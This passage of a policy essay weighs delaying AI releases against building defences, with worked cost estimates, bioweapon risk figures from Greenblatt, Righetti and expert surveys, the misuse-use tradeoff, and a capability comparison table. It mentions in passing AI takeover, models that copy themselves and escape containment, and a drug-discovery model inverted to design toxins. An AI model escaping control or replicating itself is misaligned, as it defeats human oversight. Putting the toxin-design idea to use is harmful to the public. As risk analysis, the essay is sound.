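In the example with c at one half, the delay is worthwhile only if it costs users less than $500 million a month. If c is 1, the delay saves nothing, and above 1 it adds to the damage. c can also be negative, as when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and used the time to help defenders find flaws. Nobody has measured c for AI, and there is little evidence that restrictions make people neglect defences. Conversely, if a government responds to better defences by allowing release sooner, some of the benefit of those defences is lost, although users get the model earlier.

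The example assumes that defences do nothing until they are finished. If they instead reduce the damage evenly over the 18 months, the total falls from $12 billion to $4 billion, and the worst months come just after the capability spreads. A four-month delay then saves $2.2 billion, while finishing the defences four months sooner saves $1.7 billion. So delay is somewhat more valuable than faster defence when defenders are making steady progress, but it is worth much less when they haven't started.

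Delay also needs China's cooperation. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China has not decided how to balance openness and control. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for ensuring "security and controllability". Defensive work, such as improving a hospital's backups, can start before China decides.

### No defence, or no second chance

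If nobody knows how to defend against a capability, D has no end. A four-month delay still avoids four months of a continuous harm such as fraud, but it may avoid nothing if attackers wait. When the monthly harm exceeds the lost benefits, it is better, on this calculation, to restrict the capability for as long as possible. A short delay is then useful mainly because someone might find a defence in the meantime.

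The answer also changes if one event could kill millions of people. Suppose each exposed month carries a one in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills five million, an average of 5,000 deaths a month. Over 12 exposed months the chance of an attack is about 1.2%, and a four-month delay lowers it to 0.8%. In almost 99 cases out of 100 there would be no attack with or without the delay, so the delay would look unnecessary afterwards.

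A government that underestimates the risk of a pandemic may not discover its mistake until one happens, which is a reason to give more weight to delay while the estimates are poor. But delay can also do permanent harm, for instance by holding up a medicine, so the severity of the possible harm isn't enough to decide between delay and defence.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, makes the decision to release a model depend partly on society's defences. A model crosses the risk threshold when the danger from its abilities, its likely users and the conditions of its use exceeds what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable next year if defences improve. For models between acceptable and too dangerous, the framework proposes staged or restricted release.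 But it relies on an overall judgement rather than numbers, which leaves a lot of freedom to a developer that wants to publish.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) considers the most serious case, models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that publishing such models, rather than keeping them closed behind good safeguards, would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19.

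Greenblatt values each death at $1 million to $10 million, including the wider economic damage, which gives a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, open release would have to raise GDP by about 0.1% to 1% compared with closed release of the same models. He doubts it would raise GDP that much.

The estimate depends on how many even slightly competent people would attempt an attack and how deadly it would be. He thinks open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people by his figure, so an increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 deaths a year on average. The rest of the estimate must come from a larger increase in probability or from worse pandemics. He also worries that one well-publicised attack could inspire others.

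*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) reached a lower figure with a more detailed model. The model covers individuals and very small groups, and multiplies the number of people able to make a virus by the share who would try, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the likely deaths. Righetti supposes that AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. Without further protection, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 for the second number. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower estimates.

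*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts to estimate the annual risk of any human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

| Estimate | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Additional expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
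| Greenblatt | Rises by somewhat more than 0.1 points | About 100,000 |
| Righetti | Rises from 0.15% to 1.0% | 12,000 |
| Righetti's reviewers | Rises from 0.1% to 0.6% | 6,000 |
| Survey of 46 experts | Rises from 0.3% to 1.5% | Not estimated |

Righetti expects a larger increase in the chance of an epidemic than Greenblatt does, but a much less deadly epidemic, with a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths. Righetti also puts the damage at about $100 billion, which matches the bottom of Greenblatt's range only because Righetti combines about an eighth of the expected deaths with a higher value for each. At Greenblatt's values, Righetti's 12,000 expected deaths would cost $12 billion to $120 billion, so open release would have to add only about 0.01% to 0.1% to GDP to make up for them.

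All of these estimates rest on judgement, since nobody has caused an epidemic with the help of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after the trial in which AI gave novices no significant advantage in the laboratory. They also predicted that the chance of an outbreak would only double if a future trial found novices five times as successful with AI.

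### Why Greenblatt would accept the deaths

Greenblatt considers open release at this level harmful in its direct effects, but thinks it probably does more good than harm overall because it could lower the risk of AI takeover, which he puts at roughly 30%. Access to the weights lets safety researchers outside the big companies retrain capable models and study their internal workings. Open models also make more people aware of what AI can do.

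A very small change in takeover risk is enough to determine whether open release saves lives overall. Greenblatt expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. If a year of open release killed 100,000 people, lowering that expected toll by one part in 16,000 would offset those deaths, and raising it by the same amount would double them. Nobody can measure an effect that small. Greenblatt acknowledges that open models could also increase the risk, for example by helping outside researchers build more capable AI, and he doesn't try to justify his overall judgement in full.

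A commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, developers could keep the most dangerous models closed with little loss to safety research. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit of open models to safety research was quite uncertain, but he expected researchers to use larger models over time. He also said the benefit would shrink if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

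Given these doubts, he does not campaign for open release, which he calls "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. But he argues that people mainly worried about takeover should not campaign against it at this level of capability. He expects open release to become harmful once models can make AI research progress about 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and keep running without human help. He is less certain about models that greatly speed up the development of new biological weapons, but thinks releasing such models openly would probably be harmful too.

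His estimate also depends on what defences exist. He thinks that removing virology from training data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and that much better screening of DNA orders and customers could remove most of it at this level of capability. The experts surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* expected a similar benefit from combining prevention and defence. They predicted that closed weights with strong safeguards, together with compulsory DNA screening, would bring the risk back close to its original level.

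### What openness is worth

Direct evidence on the economic value of open-weight models is scarce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a study's estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to GDP in the long run. That is more than twice the top of Greenblatt's range.

The comparison overstates the benefit of open AI, because the 2.2% covers all open-source software. Delaying the open release of one dangerous model would sacrifice only the benefits that require its weights, since existing open models would remain available and many people could use the new model through its developer. As an illustration, if open AI eventually added as much to GDP as open-source software, and a tenth of that depended on having the newest models, the benefit would be 0.22% of GDP. That would outweigh the deaths in Righetti's estimate, but not those in Greenblatt's unless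 each death is valued at less than about $2 million.

GDP also doesn't measure some of the benefits. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai lists independent checks on developers' claims, versions for languages that large companies neglect, and less concentration of power. It cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as saying that such benefits may outweigh the additional risk. But the report makes that statement about models "not capable enough to be dangerous", a condition the framework omits.

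### When a restriction is worth the lost uses

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call the conflict between preventing harm and preserving good uses the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They compare the harm from misuse with the value of legitimate use, and then ask how well a restriction separates the two. Put simply, a restriction is worthwhile, leaving aside the cost of running it, if

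(harm from misuse / value of use) × (share of misuse harm prevented / share of use value lost) > 1

Suppose a drug-discovery model provides $10 billion of benefits a year and causes $500 million of expected harm. A ban that eliminates 90% of both prevents $450 million of harm but loses $9 billion of benefits. A filter that eliminates 80% of the harm and 2% of the benefits prevents $400 million of harm and loses $200 million of benefits, so it yields a net gain of $200 million a year, even though the model does far more good than harm without it.

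Anderljung and Hazell normally prefer measures that act after someone has tried to misuse a model, because by then it is easier to tell what the person is doing. A developer whose model writes a persuasive email often can't know whether it is for marketing or spear phishing, while a bank can see that the recipient is about to send money to a stranger. They think restricting a capability is most justified when later measures are not enough, when misuse could do severe harm, or when the restriction hardly affects legitimate users. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary of their paper, they add that not all of these conditions have to hold.

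Anderljung and Hazell's example of toxic chemicals meets the first two conditions. In 2021, two researchers changed a drug-discovery model so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within hours, on a 2015 laptop, it produced more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The public is hard to protect against an unknown poison. Anderljung and Hazell therefore favour offering such models only through an interface that blocks highly toxic results, with an approval process for researchers who need such results.

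The researchers used public data and software, so a determined person could build a similar model. Anderljung and Hazell think reducing the number of people who can do harm is still worthwhile, but that controls on making the chemicals are probably more important.

By this test, delaying an open release can be better targeted than it looks. If the developer offers the model through its own service in the meantime, most legitimate users keep most of the benefits, while safeguards hinder attackers. The delay mainly burdens people who need the weights themselves, such as safety researchers and firms that can't send their data abroad.

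The formula leaves out the political drawbacks of restrictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan want a stronger justification for restrictions that respond to harm nobody has yet demonstrated, burden people who are not responsible for it, or bypass normal lawmaking. They also ask supporters of such restrictions to say where they would stop, for example whether they would limit the movement of AI researchers between countries. A delay with a fixed end date and a list of defences to complete meets this demand better than an open-ended ban.

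### Four capabilities compared

| | Software flaws | Help with making pathogens | Sexual deepfakes | Loss of control of an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until it spreads | Four to seven months | Not measured | Has already spread | One advanced developer may be enough |
| Time to build defences | Weeks to years | Months for screening, longer for vaccines | Laws and removal rules exist but work unevenly | Unknown |
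| Worst case | Deaths and long disruption, though most systems recover | Millions of deaths | Lasting harm to many individual victims | Permanent loss of human control |
| Good uses lost to restriction | Many, since defenders need the same skills | Few, if it covers only specialised knowledge | Almost none for undressing apps, more for general image models | Many, since it would affect the most capable models |
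| Effect of delay on defences | Helps if defenders get early access | Helps if governments use the time | Little left to delay | Helps only if safety research keeps up |
| Better mix | A short delay for repairs, then defence | The longest practical delay, with screening and stockpiles | Defence, and removal of the easiest tools | Limits on development, with human oversight |

The calculation for software flaws comes closest to the worked example, because harm is frequent enough to measure and a few months is enough time to repair many flaws. A longer restriction would have greater drawbacks, because it would also keep the tools from the thousands of organisations that have to protect themselves.

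Delay is most valuable for pathogens, but it may be hard to obtain. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on one test of practical biology knowledge. This suggests that governments should not count on a long delay, although a gap in scores doesn't directly measure a gap in time. Screening and stockpiles are worth having even if the more alarming estimates are wrong, because they also protect against natural outbreaks and attackers who don't use AI.

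The right response to sexual deepfakes depends on the tool as well as the capability. Anderljung and Hazell use DeepNude, an app made to undress people in photographs, as an example of AI that should not exist. Even a crude ban on such apps passes their test, because the apps have almost no good uses. A general image model, however, has many legitimate uses, and prompt filters can block harmless requests while missing harmful ones. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers delay wide release of such models until platforms can reliably detect sexual deepfakes, but that advice comes too late for models people have already downloaded.

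It is less clear whether delaying open release would help prevent loss of control. The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework excludes loss of control because it finds no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases the risk. Greenblatt expects publication to become dangerous once models can copy themselves and survive without help, since nobody could then withdraw them. A system could also escape from a company that never meant to publish it, and preventing that requires limits on what developers build and requirements for how they contain it.

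### Where adaptation's supporters expect it to fail

Supporters of adaptation recognise its limits. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. AI changes faster, and its role in causing harm is often harder to trace. Adaptation may also come too late if early damage makes later damage harder to prevent. Their example is sudden mass unemployment, which could cause so much political instability that governments would struggle to respond.

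Toner, who doubts that the buffer will always be long enough, supports keeping the most advanced models private for a while. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are more opposed to restrictions, concede that limiting access might help in the short run. The disagreement over software flaws is therefore partly about how long a delay should last and who should have the power to impose it.

Toner's case for adaptation excludes AI that escapes human control. Bernardi and colleagues, however, suggest some measures against a gradual loss of control, such as requiring people to approve high-stakes decisions and protecting whistleblowers. As a last resort, government agencies would remove harmful AI systems from powerful positions, much as competition authorities act against companies, but this can work only while the agencies still have the power to do it.
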